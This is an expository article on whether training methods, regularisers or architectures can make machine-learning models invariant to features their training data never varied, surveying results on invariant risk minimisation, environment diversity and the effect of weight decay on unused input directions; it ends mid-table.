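# Can training methods or architectures create invariances absent from the training data?

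## What would it mean for a model to ignore something its data never varied?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Suppose an engineer trains one to recognise road signs, using only photographs of upright signs in daylight. Someone then gives it a photograph taken with the phone turned sideways, or one taken at midnight. The engineer would presumably want the same answer as for the upright, daylit version of the scene. The question is whether any training method or architecture can ensure this when the training photographs never varied in tilt or light.

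Without intervention, a model often fails when something that was constant in its training data changes. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) tested sign-recognition models on night photographs from Indian roads. One detector trained only on daytime images scored 5.31% on a standard measure of how well it finds and labels signs, compared with 91.82% after training on the same images plus an equal number of night ones. The gap was smaller when the researchers cut out the signs beforehand and the model only had to name them. It named 71.81% correctly after daytime training and 93.92% with the night images added. The daytime images came from a separate collection, so they probably differed from the night images in more than light.

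Tilting photographs can also make a model less accurate. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) took five current models that reconstruct a 3D scene from a set of photographs and turned three of the twelve photographs in each set sideways. Every model became worse at working out where the cameras had stood, by 0.03 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' own confidence scores were little help in detecting this. For the two models whose accuracy fell most, a rotated photograph scored lower than an upright one in 70% and 62% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. Shi and Gong used the models as released and did not control what the models' training photographs had contained, so the experiment measures how much rotation reduces accuracy but does not show why.

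### The terms

Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input and *T* for some change to the input, such as a quarter turn or a dimming of the light. The model is **invariant** to *T* if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every input *x*. The output stays the same when the input changes in that way. "Every input" includes inputs unlike anything in the training data, which is why a handful of successful tests cannot establish an invariance. Usually *T* stands for a whole family of changes. A family of reversible ones, such as all rotations, forms what mathematicians call a group, and all the versions of a single input that the group produces make up that input's orbit. An invariant model gives one answer across each orbit.

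Sometimes the output should change with the input. A model is **equivariant** if f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing (*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, 2025). In the usual example, which Lippmann and Hamprecht use in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged but rotates the forces on its atoms. So a model that predicts energy should be invariant to rotation, and a model that predicts forces should be equivariant. Shi and Gong's test with photographs also calls for equivariance, because turning a photograph should turn the estimated camera by the same amount.

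A **distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs, or the relations between inputs and labels, that a model meets in training and those it meets in use. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give the idea a convenient form. They describe each image *x* by a list of attributes *y*, such as shape, colour or the hospital that took the scan, and split the probability of meeting an image into two factors:

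p(y, x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what a given combination looks like. On this account, a shift changes only the first factor, so a red square looks the same as it did in training but may appear more or less often in use, or for the first time.

A **core feature** determines the label in both training and deployment. A **spurious feature** predicts the label in training but not reliably afterwards. In an example from *DDB* (2025), models learn to identify blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour is the core feature, but most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so a model can score well by using gender or hair length. In statistics, "spurious" instead describes any correlation that is not causal, even if it is stable and useful. As *The Pragmatic Frames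 of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out, tides are correlated with how bright the night is because both depend on the moon, although tides do not cause the brightness.

The last term is **inductive bias**, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a network that adds three-digit binary numbers without error but may still fail on four-digit ones. It could have learned to carry or memorised a table of three-digit sums. Either would give a perfect training score, so something other than the examples must determine which one it learns. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias in this sense as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the training examples,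 and argued that no learner can predict anything new without such a bias.

### Three ways for data to lack variation

People use "the data never varied a feature" to mean different things. Suppose the task is to name a shape, whatever its colour. The table shows three training sets, each followed by a test case that the set did not contain.

| Colour in training | Training examples | New case | Rules that fit every training example |
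|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Red squares, red ellipses, red hearts | Blue square | Go by shape; or go by shape if the object is red and otherwise answer "heart" |
| Perfectly correlated with the label | Red squares, yellow ellipses, blue hearts | Blue square | Go by shape; or go by colour |
| Varied for some classes only | Squares and ellipses in red, yellow and blue; hearts only in red | Blue heart | Go by shape; or go by shape if the object is red and otherwise choose between "square" and "ellipse" |

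The classifier with its upright, daylit photographs belongs in the top row. A **constant feature** has the same value in every training example, so it cannot help to predict the label, and training gives the model no reason either to rely on it or to suppress a response to it. Much of the published evidence on changes such as new colours or new hospitals leaves this case out. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods, and they tested on attribute values absent from training. But they required training to include at least two other values, because seeing several "allows the model to learn invariance". A model trained on red and blue shapes has an easier problem when tested on a green one than a model trained only on red shapes.

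A **perfectly correlated feature** does vary, but always in step with the label, so a model can learn to rely on it instead of the intended feature. The middle row's pairing of shapes and colours comes from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this with an agent that learned by trial and reward. They trained it in mazes where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to choose between the old colour and the old shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were equally consistent with "find the line" and "find the yellow thing", so the preference for colour must have come from the agent's inductive bias. Whether that counts as a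 mistake depends on what its builders wanted, which the training rewards did not specify.

In the bottom row, the data contain evidence that colour is irrelevant, but only for squares and ellipses. It is unclear whether the model will also ignore colour for hearts. Large photograph collections probably resemble this row more than the other two. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) studied ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that its main factors of variation mostly concern appearance and are specific to each class. They also found that the training data contributed more to a model's invariances than did its architecture or the altered copies of images that engineers add.

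Checking features one at a time can miss a lack of variation. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that pushes a cube to a goal and should act the same way when the camera shifts or the lights dim. Suppose that in the recordings the camera and the lights always change together in a fixed proportion. An engineer who checked each feature separately would find that both vary. Yet some other combination of the two never changes, and a learner cannot tell that combination apart from the parts of the scene that really are stable.

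### The limit claim, strong and weak

The **limit claim** is that no correction, architecture or regulariser (a penalty or rule in training that favours some solutions over others) can make a model invariant to a feature its training data never varied. The claim can be read strongly, as ruling out every method, or weakly, as ruling out only methods that use no knowledge from outside the data.

One working counterexample would refute the strong claim that a model can't be invariant to something its training data never varied, and there are candidates. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe networks whose structure guarantees exact rotational symmetry, even for kinds of input absent from training. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) leaves the trained classifier unchanged and first converts each input to a standard form, using large pretrained models to select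 that form. It offers invariance regardless of the classifier's training set.

Neither example contradicts the weak form. In the first, a designer already knew that rotation should not matter and built that knowledge into the network. In the second, the knowledge came from whatever images the pretrained models were trained on. Testing the weak form therefore requires proving that the training data fit both a rule that uses the feature and a rule that ignores it, and then explaining where the missing information came from in each reported success.

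That accounting does not handle lucky defaults well. Suppose the builders of the maze agent had wanted it to seek yellow things. It would have passed over the red line, headed for the gem, and appeared to discover on its own that shape does not matter, though nobody had deliberately supplied that knowledge. If every inductive bias counts as knowledge from outside the data, then given Mitchell's argument the weak form is true almost by definition, and no experiment could count against it. It seems more useful to count luck separately. The same agent with the same training fails if its builders want lines, so its success with yellow things would not be a discovery. Experiments can measure how often the defaults of real learning methods happen to suit the tasks people set.

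### Invariance is not accuracy

A model f is invariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x), whether or not its output is correct. A model that labels every input a square is perfectly invariant to colour and to everything else. Researchers usually report accuracy on shifted data instead, but a model can be invariant and inaccurate, or accurate on shifted data without being fully invariant.

In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) found a setting where both directions are provable. Their networks take a set of points joined by weighted edges and mark which edges belong to the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. Attaching a new piece to the graph through a single edge never changes the correct marks on the original edges. One network, trained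 on 16-point graphs, was not invariant to this change even on 64-point graphs it had solved without error. Attaching a second 64-point piece to those graphs changed at least one of the network's original marks in 53.3% to 65.9% of cases, depending on the training run.

Dong and Qin then trained the same network to be invariant to such attachments and tested it on small graphs. Unwanted changes fell from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, and accuracy on unaltered graphs hardly moved. They also tested attachments with two connecting edges, chosen so that the correct marks did change. The network responded to 97.6% of these before the invariance training but only 66.0% to 79.0% afterwards, so it had partly learned to ignore attached material whether or not it mattered. Altering a weight inside the original graph would not have revealed this, because the network's response to that kind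 of change stayed near 99.5%. Dong and Qin avoided the loss by running the ordinarily trained network separately on each tightly connected block of the graph. This removed the unwanted changes and kept the wanted responses, but it required them to know how the task decomposes.

A smaller, simpler experiment in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) also shows that a network can be accurate without being invariant. The network takes a list of eight numbers and answers yes or no based on their median, spread and range, none of which depends on the order of the list. After training on 100,000 examples, an ordinary network was right 96.8% of the time, but its outputs still changed when the experimenters shuffled the numbers. With lists of 32 numbers and the same amount of training, accuracy was 81.0% and the outputs changed about six times as much. A network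 designed so that order cannot affect its output reached 99.3% on the longer lists.

A model can also be completely invariant to something it should not ignore. Dong and Qin mention the digit 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Similarly, a left arrow on a road sign points right after a half turn, so a classifier that ignored rotation would confuse the two directions. Upright photographs cannot show which signs keep their meaning when rotated.

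Nothing in dry-road training teaches a driving policy to behave differently on wet roads, and if it treats both alike, it is invariant to wetness in exactly the sense of the formula. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving policies in a simulator that models tyre grip in the rain. One had trained only on dry roads. The other had wet-road training, and on wet roads it drove more safely and reached its destination at least as often. The peak braking needed to avoid a crash averaged 58.7 metres per second squared for the dry-trained policy and 27.8 for the other. Ordinary tyres manage only about 10 on a dry road, so both policies got into situations where braking could not have prevented a crash, but the dry-trained policy exceeded the limit by much more. The policy with wet-road training also received a direct reading of the road surface and water depth, so the comparison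 does not separate the effect of the training from that of the extra input.

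## Can the training data alone show which feature to ignore?

Training a classifier usually means searching for the function that makes the smallest average error on the training examples. With ℓ as a measure of how wrong one answer is, the training loss of a function *f* on *n* examples is

L(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the *i*-th training input and yᵢ is its label. The sum contains the values of *f* at the training inputs and nothing else about *f*.

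A training set of only red shapes fits both a function *f* that classifies every object by shape and a function *g* that classifies red objects by shape but labels everything else "heart". Since the two agree on every red object, their training losses are equal, L(f) = L(g), and adding more red shapes would not change that. Similarly, when colour is perfectly correlated with the label, classifying by colour and classifying by shape give the same training loss.

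This argument limits only the loss. An architecture or a regulariser may still favour *f*, but that preference does not come from the examples.

Real correlations are usually imperfect, so the training loss does distinguish between the candidates, but it often favours the wrong one. If colour matches the label more often than shape does, the function with the lowest loss relies on colour, even if colour stops being informative after deployment. It is a separate question whether a better analysis of the same data could show which correlation will last.

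### Two worlds with the same data

Training data alone cannot, in general, show which feature to ignore, as Lin, Tan and colleagues showed in *ZIN* (2022). In their example, every data point has a shape, a colour and a label, each with two possible values. Half the data come from each of two environments, or sets of collection conditions, but nobody recorded which data point came from which environment. The table describes two worlds that could have produced the data.

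| | Shape world | Colour world |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Colour matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |
| Pooled data: both match | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Pooled data: only shape matches | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Pooled data: only colour matches | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Pooled data: neither matches | 3.75% | 3.75% |

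In the shape world, shape has a fixed relation to the label and colour is spurious. In the colour world, these roles are reversed. Pooling averages the shifting rates to 75% for shape and 85% for colour in both worlds, and multiplying those rates gives the same four frequencies (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and so on). A learner given only the pooled examples therefore has the same information in both worlds. A model that uses only shape relies on the spurious feature in the colour world, and a model that uses colour, with or without shape, does so in the shape world.

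Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this beyond the example. Let X_v be the stable features, X_s the spurious ones and P(X, Y) the pooled distribution of inputs and labels, with P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. Then there is another division into stable features X_v′ and spurious features X_s′ such that

- X_v′ differs from X_v and includes something from X_s, and
- X_v′ and X_s′, together with some noise, generate exactly the same P(X, Y).

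The theorem assumes that the data come from a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and random noise. Its stable features are the direct causes of the label. It also assumes that the learner has only inputs and labels, with no record of environments and no prior restriction on which process produced the data. Unlimited data would not help, because the two processes produce the same distribution of inputs and labels.

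Lin and colleagues built both worlds from images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. At test time, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. One method they tested, EIIL, starts from an ordinarily trained model, uses that model's behaviour to infer which environment each example belongs to, and then looks for features that are stable across the inferred environments. It scored 67.2% in the shape world, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on shape alone. In the colour world it scored 17.8%, because it still relied on shape. Someone who saw only the shape-world result might conclude that EIIL had identified colour as irrelevant from the data.

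*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes graphs in which the spurious part is more predictive than the stable part in one environment and less predictive in the other. When the environments are pooled, the two parts predict the label equally well. Two methods that try to infer the environments did worse on these graphs than ordinary training. The paper proposes adding an assumption about how the strengths of the two correlations compare.

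### What extra information breaks the tie

A date, a location or some other note stored with each example can be enough. Lin and colleagues call this auxiliary information Z and use it to split the data into groups. Write H(Y | A) for the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once A is known. Their method needs two conditions:

- For every split ρ(Z), H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). Knowing an example's group adds nothing about the label once the stable features are known.
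- For every spurious feature there is some split that does add something, so that H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) exceeds a fixed positive amount.

Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions guarantee that the method finds the stable features. Lin and colleagues also proved that the method fails if either condition does not hold. The time a photograph was taken might qualify as Z, but a direct cause or effect of the label would not, because it carries information about the label that the stable features lack. Choosing Z therefore requires some causal knowledge. The learner also can't construct a suitable Z from the inputs and labels alone, because a split that can encode the label breaks the first condition.

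Methods like EIIL replace the recorded Z with a guess about the spurious feature. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) examined when such a guess is good enough. They considered data with two spurious features, one more predictive than the other. EIIL splits the examples by whether the stronger feature predicts the label correctly. The weaker feature has the same relation to the label in both groups, so it looks stable and the final classifier still depends on it.

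### Learning from separate environments

If the data records which environment each example came from, the shape world and the colour world are easy to tell apart. How often colour agrees with the label varies between environments in the shape world, while in the colour world it is shape's agreement that varies. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) bases a training method on this difference. In its hypothetical example, green pasture appears behind 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% in another. The change in percentage is evidence that pasture is not part of what makes something a cow. Engineers usually shuffle such collections together before training, which discards this evidence.

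Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier *w*, which turns those features into an answer. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment *e*, the method solves

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e

The goal is to find a feature map Φ for which the same classifier *w* is best in every environment. If Φ passes on colour in the shape world, the best classifier relies on colour more where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time than where it does so 80% of the time, so no single *w* is best in both environments. If Φ passes on only shape, the same *w* is best in both.

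Kamath, Tangella and colleagues calculated the effect in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). They trained on the shape world's two environments and tested on a third in which colour matched the label only 10% of the time. The ordinarily trained predictor was wrong in 90% of test cases, with a loss of 0.985. The exact IRM solution had a loss of 0.375, the same as in training.

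The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version called IRMv1. It fixes *w* at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero in an environment when scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there.

Neither version helps with a constant feature. If every object is red in every environment, *f* and *g* from the opening example still give identical outputs on all the training data, so they have the same loss in each environment and the same penalty. The same goes for a feature that is perfectly correlated with the label in every environment, because IRM can only use correlations whose strength varies between environments.

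### How many environments, and how the method fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a simple linear model. Each example has core features that behave identically everywhere and dₑ spurious features whose average, for a given label, depends on the environment. With E training environments and infinitely many examples from each, the best solution to the IRM problem is the one that uses only core features if and only if

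E > dₑ

The reason is that a model can use a weighted mixture of the spurious features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Each environment puts one equation on the dₑ weights, so such a mixture exists if there are no more environments than weights and the environments' averages are linearly independent. The mixture passes the invariance test and gives a lower training loss than the core features alone, so IRM selects it. In a new environment, its relation to the label will generally be different.

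This requirement is demanding because photographs may have many spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved only that a number of environments roughly proportional to the size of the input would suffice, but they reported that two were often enough in practice. Their coloured-digit experiment, which had two environments and one spurious feature, fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. In slides presenting the result, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that, with the right assumptions, the number of environments required might fall to the square root of dₑ, or even its logarithm.

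For non-linear models, the number of equations no longer guarantees that a predictor ignores the spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only core features on inputs typical of the training environments and all features on other inputs. With many spurious features, its IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small and it matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time. This proves that such a predictor exists and scores almost the same as the ideal one on the IRMv1 objective, but it doesn't show whether training would find it.

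IRMv1 can fail even when the environments contain all the information it needs. Kamath and colleagues gave an example in which shape matches the label 90% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. They proved that any two different environments of this kind are enough to determine every truly invariant predictor. In a test environment where colour matches only 10% of the time, the loss was 0.18 for the exact IRM solution, 0.28 for ordinary training, and 0.38 for the solution that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty grows. Strengthening the penalty therefore made the model depend more on colour. Adding more environments in which colour matches more than 72% of the time does not change this result. IRMv1 fails here because its simplified penalty checks only whether rescaling the outputs would help.

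Sampling noise can also make the strict method fail. Kamath and colleagues replaced a stable 25% error rate with measured rates of 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, roughly the variation a finite sample might produce. The only predictor that then passed the strict scaling test was one that outputs zero for every input, which is invariant but useless.

Even a perfect test of invariance may accept several sets of features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that if the direct causes of the label form an invariant set, adding any features that are not effects of the label gives another invariant set. The direct causes are the smallest such set, and identifying them requires two further conditions on the environments. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples in which two candidate sets remain with two environments, and only one remains after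 a third is added. The remaining set contains both features in one example and a single feature in another, so always preferring the smaller set would not have been safe.

Extending an invariance from the training environments to unsampled ones requires a further assumption. Kamath and colleagues considered families of environments that vary with a parameter, such as how often colour matches the label. If the data distribution merely changes continuously with the parameter, a relation can hold over a quarter of the parameter's range and fail beyond it, so a learner can be misled even with data from every value in that quarter. If the distribution is an analytic function of the parameter, its behaviour on any small interval determines its behaviour everywhere. In that case, for finite sets of inputs and labels, the distributions at almost any two parameter values are enough to identify the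 predictors that are invariant across the whole range. Data from the training range cannot confirm that the distribution is analytic outside it, so this has to be assumed.

### Diversity and the cost of searching

Ten environments that hardly differ may be worth less than two that differ a lot. Zhou, Li and colleagues put numbers on this in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). Take all the examples whose core features have the value *x*, and compute the average of spurious feature *j* among them in each environment. Let Δⱼ(x) be the gap between the highest and lowest of these averages. Zhou and colleagues define the separation parameter as

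γ = √( 𝔼[ maxⱼ Δⱼ(x)² ] )

where 𝔼 averages over the core features. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between any two environments in the average of any spurious feature.

In their model, each spurious feature equals the label times some strength, plus noise, and only the strengths can differ between environments. If the strengths are the same everywhere, γ = 0 and all the environments have the same distribution. Every feature then has the same relation to the label in every environment, so every candidate passes the invariance test and no amount of data can identify the stable ones. This happens even if a spurious feature varies widely within each environment, as long as it varies in the same way in all of them.

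When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|𝓔| · γ²)

where *d* is the number of input dimensions, *k* the number of stable ones and |𝓔| the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples the data required. With fewer than half the critical number of examples, every method has a worst-case error above some fixed amount. With more than twice as many, a method exists whose error shrinks as data accumulate. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 took the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

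The number of environments still matters in Zhou and colleagues' formula, although they conclude that diversity matters more. A large γ shows only that at least one spurious feature varies a lot. The formula also requires variation in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues give in different notation. Problems with more structure can need fewer environments.

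Even with enough data from enough environments, finding the right features may take too long to be practical. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any useful set of features gives the same linear predictor in two environments. This means that no algorithm can decide it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard even when the data uniquely determine the right answer.

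Zhou and colleagues reached a related result for randomly generated problems with a single stable direction. Trying every candidate finds this direction from a moderate number of examples but takes exponential time. Any efficient algorithm that came close would also solve a sparse-recovery problem, in which a few relevant variables are hidden among many. Zhou and colleagues assume this problem is hard. They motivate the assumption with known results about finding hidden clusters in random graphs but do not derive it from them. Their conclusion therefore depends on this assumption, unlike Gu and colleagues'.

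Both results concern specially constructed cases. Zhou and colleagues list kinds of structure that make the search manageable, such as spurious features whose correlations with the label visibly change between environments while those of the stable features stay the same. A designer who knows the data has such structure can choose a fast method that exploits it. Knowledge from outside the data can therefore save computation as well as help choose between features that the data support equally well.

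### What the theorems leave open

These results support the weak form of the limit claim, for learners that use only the data, but not the strong form. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that for every learner there is some world in which it picks a wrong feature, but not that every learner picks a wrong feature in the world it is in. A learner built always to go by shape will be right in the world where shape is the correct feature, even though the data alone could not show that it is.

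The learner's assumptions need not be deliberate. In Lin and colleagues' colour world, a model trained in the ordinary way, with no record of environments, scored 80.1% after the shift, not far below the 85.0% of a model trained on colour alone. It relied on colour because colour was the stronger signal, which in that world was also the stable one. In the shape world, the same reliance on the stronger signal led to a score of 14.5%.

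Recording the environments does not remove the need for assumptions either. IRM discards whatever varied between training environments, which is right only if it might vary harmfully in use. Gu and colleagues describe a classifier for cows and camels trained where the usual background accompanies 95% of the animals in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background, which can make it less accurate if the usual background still accompanies more than half of the animals where the model is used. Whether to accept that loss of accuracy depends on where people will use the model, which the training data do not show.

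## What does a network do with an input that never changed, and can regularisation make it ignore it?

When many functions fit the training data equally well, training still ends at one of them. If a feature is constant in the training data, we can calculate which function that is. The result depends less on the data than on the network's random initial weights and how engineers encoded the input.

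### An input that is always zero

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, start at random values. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the training loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that has no effect on the training loss therefore keeps its random starting value.

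He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, show the consequence with linear regression. Suppose the model is

f(x, y) = w_x · x + w_y · y

and the second input, *y*, is zero in every training example. The term w_y · y is then zero whatever w_y is, so training adjusts w_x and leaves w_y at its starting value. If that value was 0.3, the finished model's output rises by 0.3 when *y* changes from 0 to 1. This reaction is left over from the random start and has no basis in the data.

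Deep networks have the same problem. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and often passes the sum through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on input *j* is δ · xⱼ, where δ depends on the later layers and the label. If xⱼ is always zero, this derivative is also zero, however deep the network is. He et al. proved that the first-layer weights on such inputs keep their starting values in deep ReLU networks, whether each training step uses all the data or a small random batch.

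The network's sensitivity to the input can still change during training, because the later layers learn and may amplify or dampen what the first layer passes on. He and colleagues found that training deep networks without ReLUs could either reduce or increase their sensitivity to an unused input, depending on the initial weights.

An unused direction can also be a combination of inputs, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. He et al. trained a classifier to 98.14% test accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then found the combination of pixels that varied least across the collection. When they changed the first-layer weights along that combination, the output for an image of a 2 changed only if they also changed the image along it.

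### How strongly the trained network reacts

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of this leftover reaction. Each of their inputs is a list of *d* numbers, but all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace *P*, a flat surface through the origin, like a plane in three-dimensional space. *P* has d − ℓ dimensions, so there are ℓ independent directions in which the training data never vary. The network is

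N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

where the sum runs over *m* hidden neurons. The vector wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron *i*, and each of its entries starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which is a standard choice. The output weights uᵢ are 1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training leaves them alone.

Take any point x₀ in *P*, and let *k* be the number of hidden neurons that are active there, meaning that their weighted sum is not negative. Let *G* be the length of the part of the network's gradient that is orthogonal to *P*. It measures how fast the output changes as the input moves away from *P* in the steepest perpendicular direction. The two bounds are

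G ≥ √( kℓ / (2md) )

G ≤ √( 2kℓ / (md) )

and each holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. The number of training examples and their labels do not appear in either bound. Training can affect them only through *k*.

Suppose the inputs are 784-pixel images, 500 directions never vary and half the neurons are active. Then d = 784, ℓ = 500 and k/m = 0.5, so *G* is between about 0.40 and about 0.80. The chance that either bound fails is less than one in a trillion.

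A steep gradient does not prove that a small change can flip the predicted class. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved separately that, under certain conditions, moving any point in *P* along a single direction orthogonal to *P* flips its predicted class. When a fixed share of the neurons is active and a fixed share of the directions is unused, the change needed is at most proportional to the network's output at that point. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which they describe as a technical limitation. This limitation is severe, because with d = 784 and ℓ = 500 it allows only two hidden neurons. The bounds on *G* do not have this restriction.

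Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) pointed out in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the effect depends on training for a finite time. The usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, so in theory the useful weights grow forever while the unused ones stay the same, and the unused weights' share of the total shrinks to zero. In practice, training may never reach this limit. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once the outputs reach about log²(d), because the gradients are then tiny. Haldar and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the starting weights still matter in real training.

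### Weight decay and smaller starting weights

Weight decay is a regulariser that adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a step size of η, each step of gradient descent then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, in addition to the usual move that reduces the training loss. A weight on an unused direction receives only the multiplication. After *T* steps, it is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value, and Melamed and colleagues' upper bound becomes

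G ≤ (1 − ηλ)^T · √( 2kℓ / (md) )

With ηλ = 0.0001, the extra factor after 50,000 steps is about 0.0067, which lowers the upper bound in the example from 0.80 to about 0.005. After 5,000 steps the factor is 0.61 and the bound is 0.48, so most of the reaction may remain. Weight decay needs several times 1/(ηλ) steps to work.

The alternative is to start with smaller weights. If their standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, then *G* is at most 1/√d, or about 0.036 for 784 pixels. This weakens the reaction from the first step, but the reaction does not fade any further as training continues.

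Melamed and colleagues tried both methods on networks in which every layer was trained. Their simplest data set had seven points along a diagonal line in a plane. After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed so close to the points that a small step off the line could change the predicted class. Dividing the starting weights by three moved the boundary much further from the points, measured perpendicular to the line. Weight decay with λ = 0.005 had a similar effect, and both methods also worked in a five-layer network.

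In another experiment, they reduced MNIST images to 32 dimensions and trained a three-layer network on them. When the first layer's starting weights were smaller, changes orthogonal to the data had to be larger to alter the network's answer on 200 randomly chosen images. Changes within the data's 32 dimensions were about as effective as before. Smaller starting weights had therefore made the network less sensitive to unused directions without making it less sensitive in general.

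Weight decay is less selective, because it shrinks useful weights too. He et al. trained networks with three informative inputs and two that were always zero. Stronger decay made the networks less sensitive to the unused inputs but increased their training and test error on ordinary data.

Regularisation can make a network ignore unused directions with little loss of accuracy if training lasts long enough. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* for sufficiently wide linear networks that reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements. The signals lie in a low-dimensional subspace unknown to the designer. The reconstruction error falls quickly in the first phase of training and stays low in the second, while the weights on unused directions shrink. A weaker penalty allows a smaller final error but lengthens the second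 phase, since the total number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty.

### When the constant is not zero

A feature that is always 1 presents a different problem, because its weight does affect the training loss. Suppose a linear model outputs *b* + *w* · *c*, where *c* is the feature, *w* is its weight, and *b* is the bias, a number the model adds whatever the input. If *c* is 1 and the correct output is 2 in every training example, any *b* and *w* that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly.

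If weight decay applies to both *b* and *w*, it favours the pair with the smallest b² + w², which is b = 1 and w = 1. Half of the model's output then comes from the feature. When the feature changes to 0, the output falls to 1, although the correct answer may still be 2. Training for longer does not help, because weight decay keeps favouring this solution. Removing weight decay does not help either, because *b* and *w* then receive identical updates, and both end at 1 if they start at 0.

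Leaving the bias out of the penalty solves the problem. The solution with the smallest penalty is then *w* = 0 and *b* = 2, and the model ignores the feature. Centring the input (subtracting its training average) also works. The feature becomes 0 in every training example, and weight decay shrinks *w* towards 0 even if it also applies to the bias.

The result therefore depends on how the input is coded. If the penalty applies to both w and b and the feature has the constant value *c*, the solution is w = 2c/(1 + c²) and b = 2/(1 + c²). The table shows this solution for a model trained only in daylight, with the lighting coded in four ways. The correct output is 2 by day and by night.

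| Code for day | Code for night | Weight *w* | Bias *b* | Output at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
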